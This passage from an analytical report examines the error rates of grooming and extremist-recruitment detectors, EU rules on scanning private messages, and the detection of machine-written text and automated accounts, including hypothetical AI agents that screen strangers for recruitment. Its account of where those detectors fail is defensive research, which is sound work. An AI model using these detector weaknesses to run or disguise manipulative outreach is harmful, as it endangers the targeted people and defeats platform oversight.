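Precision of 87% is impressive for a live system, and far better than laboratory error rates would suggest for a platform where grooming is rare. But the figure is hard to judge without recall, the share of grooming cases that the system catches. Yubo could reach 87% by flagging only the most blatant messages and missing every patient offender. The moderators also see only cases that the program has already flagged, which may influence their judgments.

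Appeals give little extra information. Yubo received 1,159 complaints from users in the EU in 2023 and then restored about 50 accounts. In 2024 it received 31 and restored none. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from these numbers because companies hadn't explained what the complaints were about or why they had reversed their decisions.

The Commission also mentions tools with a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion. That rate can't apply to grooming detectors, because none has been tested on anything close to 50 billion labelled innocent conversations. Matching a picture against a database of known pictures is much easier than judging a stranger's intentions.

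### One real case in 100,000 users

The accuracy a detector needs depends on the base rate. Suppose a platform has 111 million daily users, as Roblox does, and one in 100,000 is a real case. Suppose also that its detector judges each user once, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. All of these figures except the number of users are assumptions, and none describes Sentinel's actual performance.

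There are then 1,110 real cases, and the detector flags 888 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 110,998,890 users, or about 111,000 people. Its precision is therefore 888 / (888 + 110,999), or 0.8%, which means it flags about 125 innocent people for each offender it catches.

To bring precision up to one half, the detector must flag as many offenders as innocent people. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, that happens when

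*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*).

With these inputs, *f* is 0.0008%, or one innocent user in 125,000. The winners of the PAN-2012 competition, where the innocent chats included many about software, had more than twice that rate. If real cases were ten times as common, the original detector's precision would be about 7%, and a false positive rate of 0.008% would be enough for 50% precision.

The true base rate might well be higher than one in 100,000 on some platforms. In Thorn's surveys, 40% of young people said that someone online had tried to befriend and manipulate them. That figure covers approaches over years and relies on young people's own understanding of them, so it doesn't convert into a share of users on a given day.

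High accuracy, meaning a high share of right decisions, doesn't show that a detector is useful when grooming is rare. The Commission cites a review of laboratory studies in which grooming detectors reached 92% accuracy. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.999% accurate.

Platforms can improve precision by reviewing cases in stages. In the next table, a second program checks the users whom the first one flagged, and sends analysts 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones. The analysts then confirm 95% of the real cases they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent ones. These rates are assumptions too.

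| After this stage | Real cases left | Innocent users left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 888 | 110,999 | 0.8% |
| Second program | 799 | 1,110 | 42% |
| Human analysts | 759 | 55 | 93% |

If analysts spent ten minutes on each case, they would need about 18,600 hours without the second program and 320 hours with it. But each stage misses some offenders, so the recall of the whole process falls from 80% to 68%.

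The weakest assumption is that the second program can reject 99% of the innocent users. The first detector has already selected those whose chats look most like grooming, and another program that reads the same words will tend to make the same mistakes. If it rejected only 80% of them, 22,200 innocent users would reach the analysts, who would have about 3,800 hours of work. Even after their review, precision would be only 41%. A second stage therefore needs different information, such as the ages of the two users or how the account behaves with other people.

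Narrowing the search first also helps. Suppose the platform could pick out 1% of its users, for example new accounts that write to many children they don't know, and that this group included half of the offenders. The original detector would then flag 444 offenders and 1,109 innocent people, for a precision of 29%. It would miss the other half of the offenders, but the platform wouldn't need to scan the remaining 99% of users.

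To reach its 87%, Yubo would need a false positive rate of about one in 840,000 if one user in 100,000 were a real case and recall were 80%. If one user in 1,000 were a real case, a rate of one in 8,400 would be enough. So either grooming is much more common than one in 100,000 among the users Yubo checks, or its detector catches only the obvious cases, or both. A ring that sent thousands of agents onto one platform would also raise the base rate there, which would help any detector that could recognise their small talk.

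### What EU law allows

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. Companies that want to scan private messages for child abuse have relied on a temporary exception. The first expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament refused to extend it. According to Breyer, in *Chat Control*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they were continuing to scan anyway. A replacement received final approval on 23 July 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

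That replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is in force as of December 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. It allows but doesn't require companies to scan for grooming as well as for images. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes audio messages and any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". A person must confirm a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also publish the number and ratio of errors for each technology they use, with the first reports due in early 2027. If companies comply, these reports should be more informative than the earlier ones, which combined all of a company's technologies into one figure.

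Two conditions of the exception would restrict a detector of AI recruiters. First, a program that scans text may only recognise patterns that point to abuse and must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". The detectors that did best on scam conversations in laboratory tests read the whole transcript or kept a running summary of it, so it is hard to see how they could qualify. Second, the exception applies only to fighting child sexual abuse, so a platform would need another legal basis to search private messages for people recruiting adults into fraud or espionage.

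The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since the Commission proposed one in 2022. *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026) reported that a round of talks in late September had ended without a deal. The negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted messages but still disagree about grooming. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, describes the positions reported in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. The negotiators scheduled their next meeting for 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary exception continues until April 2028.

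### The dispute over private messages

The main civil-liberties objection to grooming detectors is that they have to read everybody's messages to find a few offenders, whereas image detectors can limit themselves to pictures and videos. The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data-protection bodies, raised this objection in 2022 against the Commission's proposal, which would have let authorities order companies to scan. They concluded that such general and indiscriminate analysis of text was neither necessary nor proportionate. Even the 2026 regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and that abused children need confidential ways to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

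The number of false alarms strengthens this objection. In the example above, analysts without a second program would read the private chats of 111,000 innocent people, many of them children, to find 888 offenders. The regulation requires human confirmation, which protects those people from being falsely reported to the police but means that a stranger reads their messages. According to Breyer's account of the leak, the Commission's original proposal would not have required companies to check the machine's reports at all.

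Supporters of scanning reply that privacy rules also harm people. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern in March 2026 about the end of the first exception. NCMEC received 7,691 reports of grooming about the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024, though more detection and reporting may explain some of this rise. Over the same period, reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by about two thirds. NCMEC attributes a drop in reports worldwide partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption and stopping detection.

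The best argument for text detectors is that they might stop an adult before the child sends a picture or agrees to meet, whereas matching known images finds abuse that has already happened, often years ago. No other automated method offers this for a conversation that contains only words. But the Commission's evidence that scanning works is mostly counts of images removed and children identified by any means, so it does not measure how many children text detectors have protected.

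The Commission accepted that its data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the first exception was proportionate, but found no indication that it wasn't. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, argues that the EU can't make an exception to fundamental rights permanent on that basis. He has a point, since the data were insufficient partly because companies had not supplied them.

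In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) suggest a way to avoid much of the conflict by running a language model entirely on the user's own device. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the app warns the potential victim and encourages them to report it. A human moderator sees the messages only if the user reports them. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, but they stress that the paper is not government policy.

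Like the detectors researchers have tested that are small enough to run on a phone, this would work with end-to-end encryption. Offenders can disable a detector on their own phones, but a child is very unlikely to install a modified app that lacks one. If the child reports the chat, the police receive the messages themselves. Levy and Robinson think a tip based only on metadata would almost never justify a search or an arrest. A new account that contacts many children and gets many rejections might just as easily belong to a spammer as to a groomer.

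At the rates assumed above, the app would give 125 wrong warnings for every right one. Each wrong warning would do less harm than a wrong flag on a platform's server, because nobody outside the conversation would learn of it. But people who receive many wrong warnings tend to ignore warnings, and a warning might also damage an innocent friendship, a risk that Levy and Robinson say needs more research. Offenders could also test their messages on the app first, as they could with any detector that runs on a phone.

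The warning also works only if the potential victim acts on it. This is less of a problem at the screening stage, when the target has known the recruiter for an hour rather than a month and has little to lose by walking away. But the model also has the least evidence from the conversation at that stage.

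## Whether grooming detection carries over to extremist recruitment

Researchers can train grooming detectors on hundreds of complete chats, but there seems to be no comparable public collection of private chats in which extremists recruit people. A platform worried about recruitment might therefore want to reuse a grooming detector. Whether that would work depends on three separate claims: that the two processes go through the same stages, that the same features of a conversation mark both, and that a detector trained on one works on the other. Groomers and recruiters may both flatter their targets but use different words. Even if they use the same words, the detector could fail because innocent people use those words much more often in political discussions than in children's games.

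### Similar stages

In *Digital Grooming* (2023), Nuria Lorenzo-Dus, a linguist at Swansea University, compares the online language of adults who lure children into sexual abuse, extremist groups that win people over to their views, and drug dealers who look for customers on crypto markets. She calls the dealers' sales talk commercial grooming, a term that here doesn't include romance or investment scams. She finds that all three groups rely on the same stances, which she calls expertise, openness and avidity, or roughly, seeming knowledgeable, frank and eager. The groomers use these stances to suggest that they and their targets are the same kind of people.

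A stance can appear in any message, so this is better evidence for a similar style than for a similar sequence of stages. It also describes what manipulators have in common, and someone who isn't manipulating anyone, such as an enthusiastic football coach, may sound just as knowledgeable, frank and eager. The quotations in her chapter titles suggest how different the conversations can be. The title of the chapter on sexual grooming begins "You're like my only friend", which sounds like a message to one person, while the title of the one on ideological grooming begins "Let them starve, you idiots!!!", which sounds more like a remark to a crowd.

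*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) divides radicalisation into four stages. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent in grooming for each stage.

| Stage of radicalisation | What happens | Nearest equivalent in grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A platform's recommendations show somebody provocative or extreme content | First contact, but by a person |
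| Reinforcement | Repetition makes extreme ideas seem familiar and true | Talk that makes sexual topics seem normal |
| Group integration | Extremist peers, and possibly chatbots, offer a sense of belonging | Trust-building and isolation, usually by one adult |
| Violent extremist action | A few people turn to violence | The abuse |

Grooming is only a loose match for AI-driven radicalisation, which Kunst and colleagues contrast with the "relatively linear grooming processes of the past". In their account, radicalisation doesn't require a recruiter. A recommendation system designed to hold people's attention can lead them to extreme content without any ideological purpose, and their clicks determine what it shows them next. People may move back and forth between the framework's stages or drop out. Kunst and colleagues based the framework on a review of earlier research and call it a hypothetical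 guide.

The resemblance is closer when a person does the recruiting. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Tailored Online Interventions* describes how Islamic State recruiters watched online communities for receptive people, then contacted and groomed them. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026), people who are socially isolated or unsure of their identity are among the most vulnerable, and scam workers also look for lonely people. But Islamic State recruiters also made themselves easy to find, so some recruits wrote to them first. Some grooming detectors count how often a user starts conversations, and that count would not help detect a recruiter who waits to be contacted.

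### What classifiers of extremist text pick up

The study closest to the problem is a master's thesis from the University of Virginia, Jacob Scanlon's *Automatic Detection and Forecasting of Violent Extremist Cyber-Recruitment* (2014). Scanlon built a classifier to look for recruitment, whereas most others look for extremist opinions. The data came from Ansar1, the English-language part of an invitation-only jihadist forum, where 382 members posted 29,492 messages between December 2008 and January 2010. Two judges read 192 random posts and marked those in which the writer tried to recruit, radicalise or persuade somebody to help a violent movement. One of the judges then labelled another 100. About 38 of the 292 posts (13%) counted as recruitment.

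The judges agreed on 93% of the posts they both read, mainly because most posts were clearly not recruitment. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70. Of the posts that at least one judge marked as recruitment, both marked only about 61%. If we treat one judge's labels as correct, the other has a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of about 4%. Scanlon's examples suggest why the posts were difficult to label. A report of a Somali militant's appeal for foreign fighters counted as recruitment, but a report about a man who had tried to recruit for al-Qaeda and was convicted in Germany of helping it did not.

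Scanlon reduced each post to the words it contained, ignoring their order and giving more weight to words that few posts used. In each of ten rounds, five standard classifiers learned from nine tenths of the posts and labelled the remaining tenth. Scanlon compared them by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen recruitment post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best classifier, a support vector machine, reached 0.89, and the worst reached 0.59.

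The false positive rate depends on where the operator sets the cut-off, so an AUC doesn't correspond to a single rate. Averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 100%, the false positive rate is always 1 minus the AUC, or 11% here. To estimate it at a particular level of recall, we can assume that the scores of recruitment posts and innocent posts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Recall | Estimated false positive rate | Precision on the forum (13% recruitment) | Precision if 0.5% were recruitment |
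|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| 80% | 19% | 39% | 2% |
| 90% | 33% | 29% | 1% |

These rates are much worse than those of the grooming detectors, but the task was harder. The innocent posts came from the same jihadist forum as the recruitment posts, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by recognising the website, as a grooming detector could with the decoy chats in PAN-2012.

A classifier could still succeed by detecting topics in the news rather than recruitment. The words that counted most towards recruitment in one of the better classifiers included "nigeria", "hamas", "foreign" and "somalia", and none of the ten most influential words had much to do with recruiting. "Join" and "recruit" were too common on the forum to help much. Scanlon warns that the classifier may fit the 2009 data too closely and would probably do worse in other years. On an ordinary platform, it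 might also flag Nigerians discussing their own country.

Scanlon and Gerber (2015), in *Forecasting Violent Extremist Cyber Recruitment*, used the support vector machine to identify recruitment posts and then tried to forecast the daily amount of recruitment. In Scanlon's thesis, forecasts that used the topics of earlier discussions were more accurate than assuming that the next day would be like the last. But people had labelled only about 1% of the forum's posts and the classifier labelled the rest, so a forecast could match the daily counts well even if those counts were wrong about how much recruitment took place.

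More recent classifiers use better language models but mostly look for extremist views. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 839 quotations from Wikiquote by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. The classifier correctly detected attitudes associated with extremism 81% of the time and those associated with terrorism 97% of the time. These figures don't give a false positive rate without the number of quotations of each kind. The bigger problem is that people collect quotations because they are striking, whereas a recruiter's first messages are meant to be ordinary.

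In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had language models search for extremism in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training such models. Given the same definition of extremism, which centres on hostility towards an out-group, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents, and Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had judged extremist.

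| Expert's judgment | UK government definition | Schmid's definition | Berger's definition (out-group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| News report | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only 10 of the 30 documents were extremist, although two models had labelled all 30 extremist. The false positive rate was still low. Under the UK definition, both models flagged 150 of the 200,000 documents. If half of those were wrong, as in the sample of ten, the false positive rate was only about 0.04%, though such a small sample makes this a rough estimate. None of the 30 documents contained jihadist narratives, the only subject of Scanlon's forum, so a detector trained on one kind of extremism may need retraining for another.

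Calikus, De Francisci Morales and Gionis (2025), in *Who is at Risk?*, predicted which Reddit users would later post in communities that Reddit had banned for reasons such as promoting hate or inciting violence. Their best model had a recall of 82% and a precision of 62%. These figures and the model's accuracy exactly fit a test group of 408 users, in which the model caught 89 of 109 high-risk users and wrongly flagged 54 of the other 299, a false positive rate of 18%.

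The model relied most on how active people were in communities full of toxic language, and on how much misinformation those communities shared. Words expressing anger, hate or nervousness mattered much less. A private conversation doesn't directly show which communities someone visits, so it would lack the most useful signals. Calikus and colleagues also applied the model to 100 active users from each of several other communities, including a science forum, and concluded that even neutral communities contained extremists. But the model's false positive rate was 18%, so it would flag about 18 of every 100 users in a community with no extremists.

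This model looks for potential recruits rather than recruiters. None of these studies measured whether a recruiter asks personal questions, offers sympathy or suggests another app, so they can't confirm that recruitment and grooming share those features. Lorenzo-Dus's comparison is still the main support for that claim.

### No published test of transfer

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains a detector on grooming or scam chats and tests it on extremist recruitment, or the reverse. The nearest work is *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023), which extracts key phrases from chats about grooming and drug dealing to help investigators. Using one method for both crimes does not show whether a detector trained on one would work on the other.

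Transfer is uncertain even within grooming. Bihani and colleagues warn that models trained on sting operations may generalise badly to real victims. The crime and the target's supposed age are the same in those two settings, but both would change in a move to extremist recruitment.

A detector might also transfer by recognising manipulation whatever its purpose, but this is still difficult for models even within a single type of crime. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 177,989 user reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations of 20 kinds. It found that language models detect some signs of a scam but are poor at tracking how the manipulation escalates from turn to turn. This is compatible with the high recall of the best scam detectors, since recognising a scam is easier than working out how far it has progressed.

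### Adults, politics and groups

A grooming detector benefits from the age gap. If a platform knows its users' ages, an adult stranger who asks a child whether their parents read their messages is suspicious in almost any wording. The sexual conversation that comes later is generally a crime in itself. An adult who asks another adult about family, work and faith is doing nothing unusual, and may lawfully go on to criticise the government, praise a religion or invite them to a meeting. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom bans extremist speech as such. A detector of extremist recruitment would have to tell a recruiter for a violent group from a recruiter for a peaceful one, perhaps before either had mentioned the group.

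The target's reaction may not help detect recruitment either. *Vulnerable online* describes an experiment with 721 participants in which people with a low or moderate risk profile identified less with a violent online political group than with non-violent ones. Those with a high-risk profile were equally likely to identify with either. A detector that treated enthusiasm from high-risk people as a warning sign would therefore also flag their conversations with lawful campaigners.

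Recruitment often takes place in groups, whereas the PANC grooming dataset contains only two-person chats. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) notes the same limit in work based on an earlier dataset of manipulative dialogues, and introduces 220 dialogues with more participants, taken from reality shows. In a recruiting group, one member might welcome a newcomer, another sympathise with their troubles and a third suggest a private call. A detector that scored each member separately might flag none of them.

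Researchers' use of reality shows also suggests how hard it is to get real private conversations. Recruits who agree with the recruiter have no reason to report the chat, and those who later change their minds may fear prosecution. Public posts are easier to collect, but their vocabulary changes with events, as Scanlon's word list illustrates, and members of a movement may adopt coded terms to avoid moderation. In *Everyday Extremism & Artificial Intelligence*, Askanius, Filiou and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms have built filters for openly violent or extremist language but have put far less effort into understanding coded language.

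False alarms would also fall more heavily on some communities. The Combating Terrorism Center found that Islamic State supporters looked for recruits in mainstream Muslim networks as well as radical ones, so a platform that searched where the recruiters were would mostly read messages from innocent Muslims. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of most users but 5% of those in a community that makes up 4% of the platform, perhaps because it misreads religious expressions. That community would receive 17% of all false alarms. Askanius and colleagues add that platforms typically write their moderation rules with little input from the marginalised communities the rules are supposed to protect.

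### Trust-building and the move to a private channel

A better argument for transfer is based on behaviour rather than topics. Groomers, scammers and extremist recruiters talk about different things, but they all need the target's trust and have reasons to move conversations away from moderators. A detector trained to detect personal questions, sympathy, requests for secrecy and invitations to another app might therefore work for all three, even if its training data contained no jihadist or neo-Nazi vocabulary.

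Some researchers already group these behaviours together. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 five-turn dialogues about manipulative relationships, with scenarios that include moving to a private channel, allaying suspicion and financial grooming. Half of the dialogues are paraphrases, which test whether a detector depends on particular wording. A detector that passed would meet one condition for transfer, but both halves contain the same kinds of manipulation, so the test would not show whether it could recognise others.

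Michael Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, similarly recommends watching how conversations develop over weeks instead of judging their content at one moment. The signs include growing fixation and narrowing grievances. Varga is mainly concerned with people who radicalise while talking to a chatbot, and these signs would probably appear well after a screening conversation had ended. He developed a product that monitors conversations this way, and the article gives no error rates for the approach.

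The weakness of the behavioural argument is that a feature's value depends on how often innocent people show it. The next table illustrates this with invented figures. Throughout, 0.5% of conversations are recruitment and 70% of recruiters suggest another app, while the habits of innocent users vary.

| Where the conversation starts | Innocent conversations with an invitation to another app | Share of all such invitations that come from recruiters |
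|---|---|---|
| Children's game | 2% | 15% |
| Hobby forum | 10% | 3.4% |
| Political discussion group | 50% | 0.7% |

The feature's recall carries over fully, at 70% in all three places. But in the political group, an invitation to a private chat is very weak evidence of recruitment, because ordinary activists also prefer private chats, some because they fear an employer or a government.

Trust-building messages are also hard to distinguish from ordinary support. In *Online child sexual grooming*, published on a Welsh education website, Lorenzo-Dus quotes groomers who told children "you can cry on my shoulders as much as you want" and "Keep smiling". She observes that this is the kind of support we might like children to get in healthy relationships. Such messages are even less remarkable between adults, and a helpline volunteer might send them routinely.

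Combining the two features helps less than it would if they were unrelated, because people who become friends tend to both offer warm personal support and suggest moving to another app. If each feature appeared in 10% of innocent conversations and the two were unrelated, only 1% would contain both. Because they are related, the true share could be much closer to 10%. These features could reasonably help a platform decide which conversations deserve a closer look, but they are too common among innocent adults to justify a ban or a report to the police.

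### Networks that groom children into violence

Grooming and extremist recruitment overlap most in 764, an online network that emerged around 2021, and in its offshoots. Members approach children in games and chat apps, often picking those who are lonely or already harming themselves. They gain a child's trust, obtain sexual images or secrets, and use these to blackmail the child into self-harm, hurting animals or attacking other people. Some victims go on to groom others. Parts of the network borrow neo-Nazi and Satanist ideas, though many members seem to care more about cruelty and status within the group than about any political goal.

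A grooming detector has a much better chance here than with adult recruits. The targets are children, the early conversations resemble other grooming, and tools such as Thorn's learn to recognise sexual blackmail. Detection is still difficult because many of the perpetrators are teenagers themselves, so the age gap may be small or absent, and much of the abuse happens in front of a group. A detector trained only on sexual grooming might also miss a conversation that led to self-harm without any sexual content.

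There seem to be no published error rates for detecting 764. Even low error rates would be weak evidence that a detector works on adult recruitment, because it might have succeeded by recognising child abuse. Separate error rates for conversations without sexual content would be more informative.

### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would train a detector only on grooming chats, fix its threshold, and then run it on private conversations in which extremists recruited adults. Court records might supply some of these conversations, and platforms could test the detector on their own confirmed cases without releasing anyone's messages. The innocent conversations should come from the same platforms and include people recruiting for lawful parties, congregations and campaigns, so that the detector can't score well just by distinguishing political talk from small talk.

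The researchers should compare the results with those of a detector trained on extremist recruitment itself, which would show how well any program could do on these conversations. They should also compare them with a simple rule that flags every invitation to another app, to show whether the grooming data had added anything. The test should be repeated with names, places and ideological terms masked in both training and testing. If the detector still worked, that would support the argument that behaviour carries over from grooming to recruitment even though vocabulary doesn't. Because an AI agent may hand over to a human early, the researchers should report how much the detector catches before the conversation moves elsewhere.

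The researchers would need about 60 recruitment conversations to measure a recall of around 80% to within 10 percentage points. But to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 innocent conversations with no false alarms, and they would need that many from each community they wanted to protect from unequal treatment.

Researchers testing this should report error rates at the original cut-off as well as AUC, because a detector can rank conversations just as well in a new setting and still become unusable. Suppose a detector catches 80% of grooming chats and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and the scores for both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If political conversations are more personal and secretive than children's chats, all scores might rise by one standard deviation. The AUC would stay the same, but the detector would now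 catch 97% of recruitment chats and wrongly flag 9% of innocent ones. The platform could correct this by raising the cut-off, but it would need labelled conversations from the new setting to know how far, and it doesn't have them.

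## What platforms can detect in accounts and networks

Roblox's Sentinel and other grooming detectors judge what somebody says to a child. A platform can also check whether a machine wrote the messages, whether a program runs the account, and where the account sends people. These checks don't require the platform to recognise manipulation, so it can use them even if it has no labelled recruitment conversations.

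### Whether a machine wrote the text

The best detectors of machine-written text are now very accurate on passages of a few paragraphs. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 language models to tell 1,000 human texts from 15,000 machine texts, typically 150 to 300 words long. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while models from 2026 averaged 93.7%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 99.9% on one evenly divided set of 2,000 texts, so it wrongly flagged at most about 3 of the 1,000 human texts. It missed 11 or 12% of its own texts, but no more than about 3% of any other model's. The human texts came from a public benchmark that newer models may have seen in training, so these figures could overstate their accuracy.

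Specialised detectors miss more when they have to avoid false alarms. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, calibrated detectors to wrongly flag 0.1% of human text from eight sources, including news, reviews and Reddit. Their own detector caught 55.5% of the machine text, more than any other detector that kept false alarms low on all eight sources. Much of the machine text was deliberately disguised, so a detector would probably catch more undisguised text.

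A detector's false positive rate on one kind of writing may not hold for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human benchmark text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only control web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, although a few of those pages may have contained machine text. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a detector of Russian machine text wrongly flagged 4% of news articles but 31% of pages written to rank well in search engines, when its training data excluded the genre being tested. Detectors do better on formal, carefully edited writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Applicants who had submitted several essays were more likely to have at least one flagged, just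 as false alarms add up in long chats.

### Why short messages are harder

Many detectors score each token (a word or piece of a word) by how predictable it is to a language model, then average the scores, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. An average of ten scores varies much more by chance than an average of 200, so more human messages cross the cut-off by accident. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how many more. Suppose a detector's cut-off was right for texts of *n*₀ tokens, and human writing gets the same average score at every length. The false positive rate at *n* tokens is then

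FPR(*n*) = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *n*₀)).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations, and *z* is the original cut-off in standard deviations, which is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%. At a quarter of the original length, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12%.

Janga and Zhan also tested detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. One detector measured how likely each token was. Another, Binoculars, compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable a closely related model's predictions are under that same model. For the two recall columns, the researchers chose a separate cut-off at each length so that about 5% of human text would be flagged. The last column uses the 200-token cut-off at every length.

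| Length in tokens | Recall, simple detector | Recall, Binoculars | False positive rate, Binoculars with one fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The simple detector does no better than chance on messages of ten tokens, about the length of "Sorry, wrong number! Where are you from?" Newer detectors would probably do better, but there seem to be no published error rates for private chats, where people also use slang, emojis and half-sentences.

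A platform can analyze an account's messages together instead of judging each one separately. Twenty messages of ten tokens add up to 200 tokens, and an agent that writes to hundreds of strangers soon produces plenty of text. Somebody would have to test whether detectors work as well on a collection of greetings and questions as on a continuous passage.

Even if a detector identified machine-written text perfectly, few of the accounts it flagged would be recruiting. Suppose a million ordinary users share a platform with 1,000 recruiting agents, and a fifth of the ordinary users let AI write some of their messages. The detector would flag 201,000 accounts, of which 0.5% would be recruiting. Many people use AI to translate or to correct their grammar, and Slashdot notes that Reddit's policies allow AI-written posts. Real detectors also raise false alarms. Janga and Zhan cite earlier findings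 that several detectors tend to flag people who write English as a second language, who may also have good reasons to make friends abroad. Even a perfect detector would not distinguish an AI agent from a scam-compound worker who pastes in replies from ChatGPT.

### Whether a program runs the account

A platform can look at what an account does to find out whether a program runs it. The table lists signals a first-stage agent might produce and innocent users who might produce them too.

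| Signal | What an agent might do | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Answer quickly at all hours | Customer-service bots, people who can't sleep |
| Contact with strangers | Send hundreds of first messages a week | Salespeople, job recruiters |
| Reply ratio | Get few replies, then drop most people who do reply | People on dating apps |
| Shared devices or payment | Run many accounts from one phone or bank card | Families, marketing agencies |
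| Openings | Send strangers nearly identical first messages | Charities, event organisers |

Platforms collect data about accounts and connections as well as text. In 2021 Reddit accidentally showed some volunteer moderators entries from its spam filter's log. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, a blog post by rebane2001 (2026), reproduces one entry. The entry recorded a score for the text, the account's age and reputation, the number of reports against the account, the user's internet provider, and technical details of the browser and connection.

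Of the signals platforms can measure without reading messages, the reply ratio comes closest to showing receptivity screening. Ordinary spam gets few replies, and a salesperson usually gives up because the customer has lost interest. In a staged recruitment funnel, the account itself stops replying after a few friendly exchanges, with one person after another. No published study appears to have measured how well this pattern separates recruiters from people who are choosy about whom they talk to.

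Published detectors of automated accounts mostly use public profiles and posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested classifiers on 2,432 old Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used only account data, such as age, followers and posting rate, had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the text of the profile and a sample post. Combining both raised the AUC only to 0.981. Katyal argues for relying on account history because a language model can write any text but can't change when an account was created.

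The comparison was probably too easy, though. In this collection, 46% of the human accounts but only 1% of the bots had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to well-known people and organisations. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise celebrities. The bots also date from before ChatGPT.

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied accounts run by language models. Their detector combines profile data, the sequence of posts and replies, and scores from two machine-text detectors. They tested it on Fox8-23, a set of real accounts, and BotSim-24, whose bots come from a simulation. Neither paper gives a false positive rate, but readers can calculate it from the other figures.

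| Detector and test data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of accounts were automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyal, account data, old Twitter | 89% | 5% | 93% | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, Fox8-23 | 99% | 1.8% | 98% | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues, BotSim-24 | 99.5% | 4.5% | 96% | 18% |

Behavioural data did more than text to prevent false alarms. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the system that processes behaviour and machine-text scores, recall on Fox8-23 stayed the same, but the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to about 15%. Yet profile data alone did as well as the full system on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Profiles may be that revealing, or the bots in each collection may have had similar profiles because they came from one source. In the second case, a new ring's accounts would be harder to spot.

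On some platforms, probably more than 1% of accounts are automated. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. If 10% of accounts were automated, the precisions in the last column would be between 66% and 86%, which is high enough to be useful for finding bots but not for finding recruiters. If 100,000 of a million accounts were automated and 100 of those were recruiting people, fewer than one in 1,000 of the accounts flagged by even the most accurate detector in the table would be a recruiter.

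Ng and Carley (2025) argue in *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots* that existing detectors reliably recognise automation but can't tell helpful bots from harmful ones. They add that a platform that removed every account these detectors flagged would lose bots that send earthquake alerts or comfort people under stress.

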